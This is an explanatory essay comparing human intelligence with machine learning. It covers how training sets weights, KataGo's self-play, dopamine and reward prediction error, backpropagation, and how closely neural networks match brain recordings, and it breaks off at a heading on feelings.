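# Is human intelligence fundamentally different from machine learning?

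## What is being compared, and are learning machines really programmed?

Most psychological definitions of intelligence list recognition, reasoning, memory, learning, problem solving and adaptation to one's surroundings, according to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020). Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers build a system that gets better at a task from data or practice, instead of writing out the steps themselves. It produced chatbots such as ChatGPT and the programs that beat the best human Go players. When asked whether such systems can do what human intelligence does, people often answer that human intelligence and machine learning are fundamentally different. This question is separate from whether the systems are conscious.

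The strongest form of the claim is roughly as follows. People learn throughout their lives, often from a handful of experiences, and have feelings that guide what they pursue and avoid, so they can adapt when the situation changes. An AI system follows patterns that its makers fixed in advance, towards a goal they chose. It may perform very well within those patterns, but it has no other way to respond when a situation falls outside them. The proof offered is that simple tricks have beaten Go programs stronger than any human.

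The Town of Sahuarita, Arizona, says on its IT help site that people learn from experience while AI "can only follow instructions". The Arab News opinion piece *AI is no match for the marvels of humanity* argues more carefully that generative AI picks up patterns from huge data sets with massive computing power, and that people do not train their minds that way. The philosopher Olkowski goes further in *The brain is not a computer*, arguing that the brain's signalling is too chemically complex, too slow and too entangled with the rest of the body for binary logic to capture.

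### Three readings of "fundamentally different"

These writers are not all making the same claim, and evidence that settles one version can leave another untouched.

Olkowski's argument points towards the boldest version of the claim, that no machine could ever match the brain. Establishing this would require an argument that intelligent behaviour depends on some brain process that no computer could, even in principle, carry out or imitate closely enough. Listing things that today's machines do badly is not enough, since later machines may do them well. Machine successes cannot refute the claim outright, though each one leaves fewer abilities that machines might never match.

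A more modest reading is that brains and learning machines work by different mechanisms. Evidence for or against this comes from neuroscience and from comparing the mistakes that people and machines make. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes how neurons vary in length, in the chemicals they release and in the strength and rhythm of their signals, whereas the units of an artificial network mostly do one kind of simple arithmetic. InternetUA's *ШІ виявився не таким схожим на людський мозок, як вважали вчені* (2026) reports a more direct test by a team under Kohitij Kar at York University. The researchers used 1,320 images of ten familiar objects, such as bears, chairs and faces, and a further 300 in other styles, including line drawings. Image-recognition networks predicted the responses of recorded neurons fairly well. Predicting the networks' internal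 activity from the neurons worked much less well, and the team found no such asymmetry when it compared one brain with another. So the networks probably reach similar answers partly through processes that brains do not use. This result concerns only the mechanisms of vision, and does not show whether brains or networks see better.

Human intelligence and machine learning may instead differ only in degree. Testing this view means measuring both on a common scale: how much experience each needs to reach a given skill, how each copes with a game it has never seen, how easily each is tricked, and whether the gaps shrink as machines improve. The result depends heavily on the choice of scale. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than by the skills it already has. Someone can also accept that humans and machines work by different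 mechanisms and still think their abilities differ only in degree.

The word "programmed" does a lot of work in all of this, and it is the easiest part of the popular claim to check.

### How training sets a number

As a student, Plaat was taught that computers could never do anything new because they are deterministic. He later watched game programs behave in ways that nobody appeared to have programmed into them. Much of the puzzle arises because "programmed" can mean either that a system runs written instructions or that someone wrote its particular behavior into those instructions. Every AI system is programmed in the first sense. But in a learning system, most of the instructions specify how to do arithmetic with a large set of numbers and how to change those numbers after a mistake. They contain little or nothing about how to play Go or answer a question about tax law.

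A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. Training, not a programmer, sets the weights.

A toy program with a single weight is enough to show the procedure. Suppose that it predicts the final margin in a game of Go from one player's lead in captured stones, by multiplying the lead by a weight *w*. The weight starts at 0.5. A player is two stones ahead, so the program predicts a win by 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. The player in fact wins by 4, which makes the prediction 3 points too low. A standard rule for correcting the weight is

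$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,x$$

where *x* is the input (2), *ŷ* the prediction (1), *y* the true result (4) and *η* the learning rate, a small number that engineers pick so that no single example moves the weight too far. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 1.1. For the same position the program now predicts 2.2 points. That is still wrong, but by 1.8 points instead of 3. Another round takes the weight to 1.46 and the prediction to 2.92.

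Repeating this step on the one game would move the weight towards 2. Over thousands of different games, with a small enough learning rate, the weight would settle near the value that minimises the average squared error. The average squared error is the training objective, meaning the quantity that training adjusts the weights to raise or lower. An engineer wrote the multiplication, the correction rule and the objective, but the weight's value came from the games. The step is much the same in a real network, except that there are millions of weights or far more, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out which way to change each one to reduce the error.

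### Chess knowledge by hand, Go knowledge by self-play

Older game programs had little or none of this. Their design, which Plaat traces to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, has two parts. A tree search looks ahead through the possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. An evaluation function then gives a numerical score to each position where the search stops. In minimax, the classic version of the search, the program assumes that each side will pick its best move, and works back from the scores to choose the move to play now.

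People supplied most of the chess judgement in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A simple hand-written evaluation might count a pawn as 1, a knight as 3 and a rook as 5, and deduct points for an exposed king. Deep Blue's evaluation was far more elaborate, but its knowledge also came from people. If such a program overvalues rooks, a programmer has to notice and change the number, so "programmed patterns" is a fair description of how it works.

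The border between programming and learning was never perfectly sharp, though. Arthur Samuel's checkers work of 1959 and 1967 let a machine adjust part of its own evaluation function. According to *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, Samuel fixed the value of being a piece ahead and had the program adjust the other weights to bring the scores of earlier positions closer to those of the positions that followed.

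In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) explains how he trained KataGo, an open-source Go program. KataGo began with random play and learned by self-play, which means training on games against itself, without using any human games. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a reward signal, which here is the result of the game.

For any position, KataGo's network gives two main outputs. The first is a probability for each possible move, a first guess at what is worth playing. The second is an estimate of who will win. This is a value function, which is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. It does the same job as Deep Blue's evaluation function, but it was learned rather than written by programmers.

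KataGo also searches, but by a method (Monte Carlo tree search) that does not try every move. It spends its effort where the network's guesses and the results so far look promising. At each step down the tree it picks the move *c* with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here *V(c)* is the average result that the network predicts in the positions explored after that move, *P(c)* is the network's first-guess probability for the move, and *N(c)* is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the search has tried move A 90 times, with an average predicted result of 0.55 and a first-guess probability of 0.7, and move B 10 times, with 0.50 and 0.3. The formula gives A about 0.63 and B 0.80, so the search tries B next, although A has done better so far. B's bonus shrinks as the search tries it more often, and the search goes back to A unless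 B's results improve.

The search tends to find better moves than the network's first guess, and this is what drives the learning. Training pushes the network to reproduce what the search preferred and to predict who actually won. For a single position, the core of Wu's objective is to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = 1.5\,\log\frac{1}{q} + \sum_{m} s(m)\,\log\frac{1}{P(m)} + \text{penalty}$$

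In the first term, *q* is the chance the network gave to the side that won. The term is about 0.16 if that chance was 90% and about 3.45 if it was 10%. The second term does the same for moves, where *P(m)* is the network's first-guess probability for a move and *s(m)* is the share of the search spent on that move. The last term is a small penalty that keeps the weights from growing large. Better first guesses improve the search, which then produces better targets for the network, and the cycle repeats. Each new version had to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one before replacing it in self-play.

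After 19 days and 4.2 million games of training, using at most 28 graphics processors at a time, KataGo had overtaken ELF OpenGo, Facebook's Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that ELF had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. They also found that a later KataGo network, after much more training, is competitive with top professionals without using search, so a great deal of its skill is in the learned weights.

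People still build a lot into a learning program. Wu supplied the rules and the scoring, the design of the network, the objective, and the random noise that makes the program try unlikely moves during training. He added side tasks, such as predicting which player would end up owning each point on the board. He also gave the network some ready-made Go concepts as input: how many liberties (adjacent empty points) a group of stones has, and whether a ladder (a running sequence of capture threats) would capture it. Wu tested the effect of removing parts in shorter training runs of about two days. Without the Go-specific inputs and two small rules for ending games, KataGo needed roughly 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. The hand-made knowledge therefore sped up learning but was not the source of the skill, since DeepMind's AlphaZero had already reached superhuman strength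 at Go without such inputs.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) applies the recipe to chess with limited computing power, and divides the work in the same way. The engineering covers when to stop a search, which stored positions to learn from again and where to start the practice games, while the program learns how to play chess through training.

Another, simpler argument against the idea that programmers put the skill in is that they did not have it. When AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, commentators called several of its moves surprising and even creative, and Plaat reports that human players now study its games for ideas. *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's 2025 document on artificial and human intelligence, also accepts that AI systems can propose solutions "not anticipated by their original programmers".

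### Language models

Eliza, a conversation partner from 1966, really was programmed, because Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the rules for its replies. As Plaat describes it, Eliza looked for keywords in what the user typed and applied the rules attached to each keyword to turn the user's words into a reply. When it found no keyword, it gave a stock remark.

A large language model is a neural network and does not work from a list of that kind. Developers train it first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and act. In the first stage, the network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 20%. The error, calculated with the same logarithm as in KataGo's objective, is about 1.61. Training adjusts the weights to make "Paris" more probable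 next time, and at 40% the error would be 0.92. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to grade the prediction. This objective is less narrow than it looks, because a network that has picked up some chemistry can more easily predict the next line of a chemistry textbook, and such gains accumulate over an enormous body of writing.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In *Composer*, the software company Cursor describes training its coding model on real software problems in large codebases. The model had tools for searching and editing files, and training rewarded it for solving the problems efficiently. The later Composer 2.5 builds on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and has about 1.04 trillion weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its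 Model to Its Agent*. Reading them at one per second would take a person about 33,000 years.

People design the network, select the training text, set the practice tasks and decide what to reward. They often write instructions that the model receives before a user's first message. They also build the harness, the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Much of a finished product is therefore ordinary programming, where a company can forbid certain actions with an explicit rule. But the ability to find a bug or explain a poem is in the weights, and no engineer could point to a line there that produces it.

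### What is true in "programmed patterns"

The phrase is right in that people choose the objective, and nothing in KataGo's training would lead it to give up a win for more elegant play. But the popular claim is wrong to equate a fixed objective with fixed behaviour. KataGo's objective stayed the same for 19 days while its play went from random to superhuman. The claim also leaves out that people did not choose their own brains' reward signals either.

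It is also right about what usually happens after training. Developers mostly release a model and leave its weights unchanged, which Wang and colleagues call the common case. When a user corrects such a language model, its weights stay the same. The model can use the correction as long as it remains in the current text or in notes that the harness feeds back. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents with frozen weights that learn from feedback on earlier jobs.

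One practical reason for the freeze is that a released model's test results, safety reviews and any outside approval all refer to one exact set of numbers, as *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out. If those numbers change, the records no longer describe the model in use.

Some developers still update models that are in use. Cursor reported that releasing a new version of Tab, its code-completion model, and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a similar loop for the larger model, in which users' reactions become reward signals and a new version appears about every five hours. In both cases the company's training system makes the change, not the model in the middle of a conversation. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a service that keeps adjusting an agent's weights while the agent is in use. On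 the one adversarial task tested, this method carried learning over to later situations better, and caused less forgetting, than keeping past experience in the model's input text.

In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues published a paper presenting a language model that changes its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) thinks people may come to see the paper as a turning point. The researchers tested the model by giving it a broken version of itself to repair, in which the fault could be anywhere among 27 billion weights. Repairing a planted fault is much easier than learning a new trade on the job, but the result suggests that frozen weights are current engineering practice rather than a necessary feature of learning machines.

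## Does the brain learn in the way machines do?

A brain's connections keep changing throughout life, while those in most AI products stop changing once the product is released. It is harder to say whether the learning itself works differently. The closest known match is between reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind KataGo, and dopamine, a chemical that certain cells deep in the brain release.

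### Dopamine and the reward prediction error

Many reinforcement learning programs correct themselves using the reward prediction error, which is the gap between the reward they expected and the reward they got. KataGo's training compared its estimates with the final result of each game. Temporal-difference learning, the version that neuroscientists compare with the brain, does not wait for the end. It calculates an error at every step:

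$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V(s)* is the estimated value of the learner's previous situation, and *V(s′)* is the estimated value of its current one. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds a fraction *α* of the error *δ* to the old estimate, so *V(s)* becomes *V(s)* + *αδ*. Samuel's checkers program similarly adjusted the scores of earlier positions towards those of later ones.

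Suppose a monkey hears a tone, gets a drop of juice worth 1 a moment later, and then nothing more happens. The learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting. The tone's value starts at 0, so the first drop produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and raises the value to 0.5. The second drop produces an error of 0.5 and raises the value to 0.75, and the third raises it to 0.875. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the value falls to about 0.44.

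The tone also produces an error. Just before it sounds, the monkey expects nothing. When it sounds, the expected value jumps to 0.875 although no juice has arrived, so the error is +0.875. With more training, the error at the juice shrinks towards 0 and the error at the tone grows towards 1.

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that the firing of dopamine cells in monkeys matches the error signal in temporal-difference learning, a machine-learning method that corrects its predictions of reward when they are wrong. Unexpected juice made the cells fire in a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal and no longer reacted to the juice. When the juice failed to come, their firing fell below its normal rate at about the time it was due. Computer scientists had developed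 the formula for this error earlier, partly from psychologists' theories of animal learning, so nobody had fitted it to these recordings.

With a single discount factor of 0.9, every step of delay takes 10% off a reward's value, however far away the reward already is, but people and animals tend to be much more impatient about the first bit of delay than about the rest. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, reproduced this pattern with many small learners that each had a different discount factor. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of a reward *t* steps away is 1/(1 + *t*), so the first step of delay halves the value and the tenth takes off only an eleventh of what is left.

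Another refinement came from machine learning. Game-playing programs often do better if they learn the whole spread of possible rewards and not only the average. One way to do this is to keep many estimates that respond unequally to good and bad surprises:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha^{+}\delta \ \text{ if } \delta > 0, \qquad V \leftarrow V + \alpha^{-}\delta \ \text{ if } \delta < 0$$

*Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* applies a rule of this form to two groups of cells in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An estimate with *α*⁺ = 0.3 and *α*⁻ = 0.1 settles around 0.75, and one with the two rates swapped settles around 0.25. A reward of 0.5 is then worse than expected under the first estimate and better than expected under the second.

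Will Dabney and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this variety in recordings from mice that received rewards of unpredictable size. Different dopamine cells did switch from a dip to a burst at different reward sizes, and the researchers could roughly reconstruct the spread of rewards from the cells' responses. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* extends the finding to single cells in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the primate brain. Those cells also differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors. Researchers thus predicted something new about brains from an idea that engineers had adopted because it improved their programs.

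Dopamine may have roles besides learning. *Putting desire on a budget* contrasts the learning view with a motivational one, in which dopamine affects how strongly an animal acts on values it has already learned. The two views are compatible, and the paper proposes a way to fit both into temporal-difference learning.

### The dispute over what dopamine signals

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine's match with reward prediction error is partly a coincidence. In one test, they gave mice sugar water at random times without warning. If dopamine tracked prediction error, its response to the sugar should have stayed level or shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar in the box, but it grew.

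Their alternative is a learning rule called ANCCR, short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". In the earlier example, the animal uses the tone to predict how much juice will follow. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* describes ANCCR as working backwards, with the animal starting from a reward and searching for its cause. Each cue leaves a fading memory trace. The animal takes the trace's average strength when a reward arrives and subtracts its average strength across all moments. If the average is 0.6 at rewards and 0.1 overall, the association is 0.5. If the experimenter adds free rewards between the tones, the average at rewards might drop to 0.35 and the association to 0.25.

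Both camps have tested the two accounts by giving animals extra rewards. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken a learned association more when they come without any cue than when another cue announces them, and took this as evidence for forward-looking prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* proposes instead that animals may group together different cues that lead to the same reward. As long as some cue comes before every reward, a general link between cues and rewards survives and protects the original association. This would reconcile ANCCR with the finding, but it requires an extra assumption about how mice generalise.

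*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, a further paper by proponents of ANCCR, published in February 2026, reports that mice learn from each reward in proportion to the time since the last one. A mouse would then learn no more from sixty pairings of a cue and a reward, a minute apart, than from six pairings spread over the same hour. This contradicts the usual assumption that more pairings in a given time mean more learning. The result is harder for defenders of prediction errors to explain. They could let the learning rate grow with the interval, but they would be adding that rule after seeing the result.

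The question is still open. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, an October 2026 paper that applies prediction errors to autism therapy, also describes ANCCR's causal signal as a proposal. The outcome matters less for the comparison with machines than it may seem. If ANCCR is right, the brain doesn't use the rule in reinforcement learning textbooks, but it still adjusts stored quantities after a reward, using a rule that ANCCR's inventors run on computers.

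### Does the brain have fixed objectives?

Something has to determine what counts as reward (*r*) in a brain, as in a machine. Newborns like sweet things and dislike pain without being taught. This weakens the popular contrast between people and machines that pursue a goal someone else fixed.

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposes a general theory that divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts out with almost no knowledge of the world and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume by his estimate. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that produce reflexes and reward signals. On this view, evolution provided something like a training objective, and the brain learns the rest over a lifetime.

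The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone reached a similar position. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain has many training objectives, which differ between regions and change as a child develops. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he drew on Byrnes's division and suggested that much of what evolution built into us may lie in the rewards rather than the learning method.

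Genes cannot contain a description of a tax bill or a friend's admiration. Byrnes addresses this difficulty by combining crude innate detectors with learned predictions. An inborn circuit might trigger alarm at anything small that scuttles. The learning part of the brain comes to predict that alarm from whatever tends to precede it, and eventually the sentence "there's a spider on your back" is enough to set it off.

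Innate rewards also depend on the state of the body. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. Then the researchers used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it, even though they had not yet tasted the salt in their new condition.

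The simple formula cannot produce this, because a lever with a value of, say, −0.9 would keep that value until a new experience corrected it. The rats must have stored something about what the lever led to and re-evaluated it according to what their bodies needed. Engineers have similar methods, in which a program learns to predict what will happen and separately evaluates those predictions. The salt experiment therefore rules out only the simplest machine-like account of the brain, not the more elaborate ones.

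For many people, the most natural objection will be that human goals change through culture and reflection. Someone who grew up eating meat may read an argument and become a vegetarian. Monks give up sex, and hunger strikers starve for a cause, which no innate hunger circuit would make them do.

Byrnes can reply that goals may change greatly while the reward circuits stay the same, just as the way KataGo evaluated moves changed while its objective did not. If the approval of people one admires is itself an innate reward, culture can lead a person to want whatever their community respects, even going hungry.

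This reply is reasonable, but a theorist who can posit enough innate rewards can explain any behaviour after the fact. The reply relies on rewards such as approval and fairness. Neuroscientists have located cells in the hypothalamus that drive hunger and thirst, but they know much less about any circuit for approval or fairness. The part about reflection is weaker still. People sometimes think about what rewards them and rearrange their lives to change it, for instance by avoiding old drinking companions, and nothing in KataGo corresponds to this.

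The brain probably has objectives that its owner did not choose, and to that extent the popular contrast between brains and machines is wrong. The brain differs from machines in having many objectives, which vary with the state of the body and are not written down anywhere a person could inspect.

### How a synapse changes

The artificial neuron began as a description of the real one. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued in 1943 that each brain cell works as a logic device that is either on or off, according to Quanta Magazine. Neuroscientists have since learned that brain cells are far more complex. At most synapses, the junctions between cells, an electrical pulse releases a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. *Spiking Neural Models of Neurons and Networks* locates the brain's counterpart of a weight in the endings that produce and release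 this chemical. This does not settle whether a computer could imitate the chemistry.

Sho Yagishita and colleagues (2014) found in mouse tissue that a synapse grew only if dopamine reached it about 0.3 to 2 seconds after it was active. This rule is local because the synapse needs only its own recent activity and a chemical that reaches many cells at once.

Backpropagation, which trains nearly all artificial networks, is not local. A network with two weights in a row is enough to show why. It multiplies the input *x* by a first weight *w* and the result by a second weight *v*, so that its prediction is *ŷ* = *vwx*. The corrections are:

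$$\Delta v = \eta\,(y-\hat{y})\,w x, \qquad \Delta w = \eta\,(y-\hat{y})\,v\,x$$

If *x* = 2, *w* = 0.5 and *v* = 3, the prediction (*x* × *w* × *v*) is 3. If the right answer is 4, the error is 1, and the correction to *w* is proportional to 1 × 3 × 2 = 6. If *v* were −3, the prediction would again be too low, but *w* would have to decrease. The first connection, *w*, therefore cannot change in the right direction without information about the second, *v*. A computer can look up *v*, but there is no obvious way for information about the strength of a synapse further along to reach an earlier one, and dopamine sends the same signal to all of them.

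There are possible ways round this. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) showed that a network can still learn if the error travels back through fixed random connections instead of exact copies of the forward ones, because the forward weights gradually adapt to fit. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, from April 2026, simulates circuits based on cells in the cortex that seem to signal errors. The circuits' wiring is modelled on the macaque visual cortex, and they come close to the corrections that backpropagation would make. Brain-like circuits could therefore approximate backpropagation, but the simulations do not establish that real brains do so, and the paper itself describes the hypothesis as controversial.

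When people look at a picture, the early layers of an image network match early visual areas of their brains, and later layers match later areas. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026), a paper from Meta, ran a more direct test by looking for the same ordering in the error signals that travel backwards through a network. It compared these signals with fMRI recordings, which track blood flow, and MEG recordings, which track magnetic fields, and found that the signals did not line up with the brain responses. But people in such a study are not necessarily learning much from the pictures they look at, so error signals might be hard to see even in a brain that used them.

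Brains and machines also differ in when they are active. A language model computes only when it receives a request. Brain cells keep firing in the dark and during sleep, signals travel back from later processing areas to earlier ones, and the brain learns while doing everything else.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly 175 kilowatt-hours a year. The gap in energy use between brains and machines is sometimes smaller than people assume. If KataGo's 28 graphics processors had each drawn 300 watts for the full 19 days, training would have taken about 3,800 kilowatt-hours, which is what a human brain uses in about 22 years. Many Go professionals have needed about that long to reach their peak, though their brains were also doing much else. Language models can take far more energy to train. David Patterson and colleagues (2021) estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, took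 1,287 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for more than 7,000 years. Once a model is trained, however, developers can copy it without repeating the training, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

### How alike is the activity inside?

Different learning rules could still produce similar results. To test this, researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a neural network and compare their internal activity. Most of this work concerns the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system where cells respond to whole objects.

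*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes a standard procedure, part of a benchmark called Brain-Score. The researchers average each monkey neuron's response between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appears. Using 90% of the pictures, they find the weighted mix of network units that best reproduces that response. They then test the mix on the remaining 10%, and repeat the process until every picture has been used for testing. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Other studies often report the square of a correlation, called explained variance, which is the share of the variation in a neuron's response across pictures that the prediction accounts for.

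Networks do well on such measures, considering nobody trained them on brain data. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* cites early work by Yamins and colleagues in which a network trained to sort objects accounted for more than 54% of the variance. It also describes how Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design artificial textures for particular sites in V4, an earlier visual area, meant to push firing 39% above the highest rate natural pictures produced. Results for hearing are similar. In *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*, Ahmed, Downer and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained on speech could predict the responses of squirrel monkeys' brain cells in slices of 50 milliseconds or less. For a few sites, the networks accounted for nearly all the explainable variation.

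But progress in vision has stalled. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, points out that networks still explain only about half the variance in IT, much as they did ten years ago. Part of the unexplained half is in later activity. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, found that networks explained about 50% of the first wave of IT activity but under 20% of the activity between 150 and 200 milliseconds. The brain's answer to many difficult pictures also emerged during this later activity. The researchers tested only networks that pass signals in one direction, and concluded that the brain's loops are important at this later stage.

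Most recordings also come from animals that are just looking. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026) tested 38 networks in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* and found that they predicted IT responses somewhat less well when the monkeys were actively telling objects apart. In *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, Kar (2026) reports that for moving pictures, "world models", networks trained to predict what comes next in a video, came closest to IT. But none of them reproduced how IT responses shift over time from reflecting what an object looks like to reflecting how it moves.

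### Predicting in the other direction

All these scores measure how well a network's activity predicts the brain's. In the York University study of ten familiar objects (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, March 2026), Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar also tried to predict the network's activity from the brain's, and those predictions were much weaker. In York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), Kar argues that networks that fail this reverse test are not good hypotheses about how the brain works.

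*Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), an earlier conference summary, reports recordings from 288 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques. The monkeys had to choose between two objects in 45 different pairings, and eighty people also took part. The imbalance between the two directions appeared in four different kinds of network, from AlexNet (2012) to a more recent vision transformer. The tenth of a network's units that best matched the brain were also better than the worst-matching tenth at predicting which pictures people and monkeys would get right, so the overlap with the brain is relevant to behaviour.

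Prediction between a network and a brain can work in one direction and fail in the other. Suppose a network has two units, one that tracks how round an object is and one that tracks how shiny it is, and that the two properties are unrelated. Suppose also that a brain contains cells that respond only to roundness. The network predicts those cells perfectly, for a forward score of 100%. The cells predict the first unit perfectly and the second not at all, for a reverse score of 50%. A researcher who looked only at the forward score would conclude that the two systems were the same.

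The weak reverse result might also come from recording too few cells. A few hundred sites are a tiny sample of the inferior temporal cortex (IT), and some unrecorded cell may track shininess. Muzellec and Kar partly address this in their published toolkit, *Reverse Predictivity* on PyPI, which also predicts one monkey's neurons from another's and uses the result as the highest score one could reasonably expect. Small samples worked well enough between monkeys, but they might still miss rarer features that a network represents with many units.

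Mineault instead favors the explanation that networks learn many fragile features that help on the training pictures but do not carry over to new ones. As evidence, he cites Muzellec and Kar, who found higher reverse scores in networks whose training included pictures slightly altered to fool them.

The gap also depends on how engineers train the network. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, added a term to the training objective that pushed a network to concentrate its activity in fewer independent patterns. They used no brain data in training. The neurons' ability to predict the network rose from 12% to 29%, while the network became worse at predicting the neurons. To combine the two directions they used a score from Muzellec and Kar that penalises imbalance:

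$$\text{BPI} = \frac{2\,R_{\text{fwd}}\,R_{\text{rev}}}{R_{\text{fwd}} + R_{\text{rev}}}$$

For example, a forward score of 50% and a reverse score of 12% give a combined score of about 19%, although their ordinary average is 31%. In the experiment, the combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. The experiment used only one type of network and one set of recordings, but it suggests that part of the mismatch comes from the choice of training objective, which engineers can change.

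### What a one-way match can show

A good forward score shows that the network contains the information needed to predict a neuron's activity, in a form that a simple weighted sum can extract. This is a substantial finding about systems that learned from labelled photographs or recorded speech, but it does not show that the network computes its answer as the brain does. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) warns that a single network unit could in principle "explain" thousands of brain cells with roughly similar preferences.

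A good match with brain data does not single out one network design. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine designs with fMRI scans of people viewing 62 objects. After training and some fitting to the brain data, all nine predicted the brain responses well, but they cannot all be correct accounts of how the brain recognises objects. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain* found that researchers could remove all the units that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places and still predict the brain regions that specialise in them. A network's ability to predict brain responses evidently does not depend on its being organised like the brain.

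Some matches between language models and brains are artefacts of the testing method. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* re-examined studies that compared language models with recordings of people's brain activity during language tasks. Several had shuffled the data before dividing it into a part for fitting and a part for testing, so closely related moments could end up in both. When the researchers kept neighbouring data together, the ranking of GPT2-XL's 48 layers by similarity to the brain roughly reversed on one data set, with correlations of −0.60 to −0.86 between the old and new patterns.

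Researchers are developing stricter tests of how closely neural networks match brains. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes that researchers should compare a network with a brain using only the kinds of conversion they need to compare one animal's brain with another's. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that predicted brain activity about equally well but differed in how well researchers could use them to create pictures that set a monkey's neurons to chosen levels of firing.

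Neuroscientists disagree about how much prediction alone is worth. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) defends prediction by pointing out that earlier models, designed around features people could interpret, consistently failed to predict large-scale brain activity. The Transmitter's *Trading places* counters that explaining a mechanism requires interfering with its parts, which no prediction score can replace. Several teams are nonetheless pursuing prediction, spending tens of millions of dollars on networks trained directly on brain data, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

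Drawing on work by Linsley, Feng and Serre, Mineault reports that networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting IT, but only up to about 70% accuracy on a standard test. Above that, the more accurate networks matched the brain less well. This may be the most telling trend for comparing human and machine intelligence, because machine vision has kept improving while becoming less like ours. That supports the view that the mechanisms differ and counts against the idea that a machine has to copy the brain's mechanism to match the brain's abilities.

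## What do feelings add to human intelligence?

People often attribute human flexibility partly to feelings. Much of the evidence that feelings improve thinking comes from people whose emotional reactions faded after brain damage.

### Elliot and the somatic marker hypothesis

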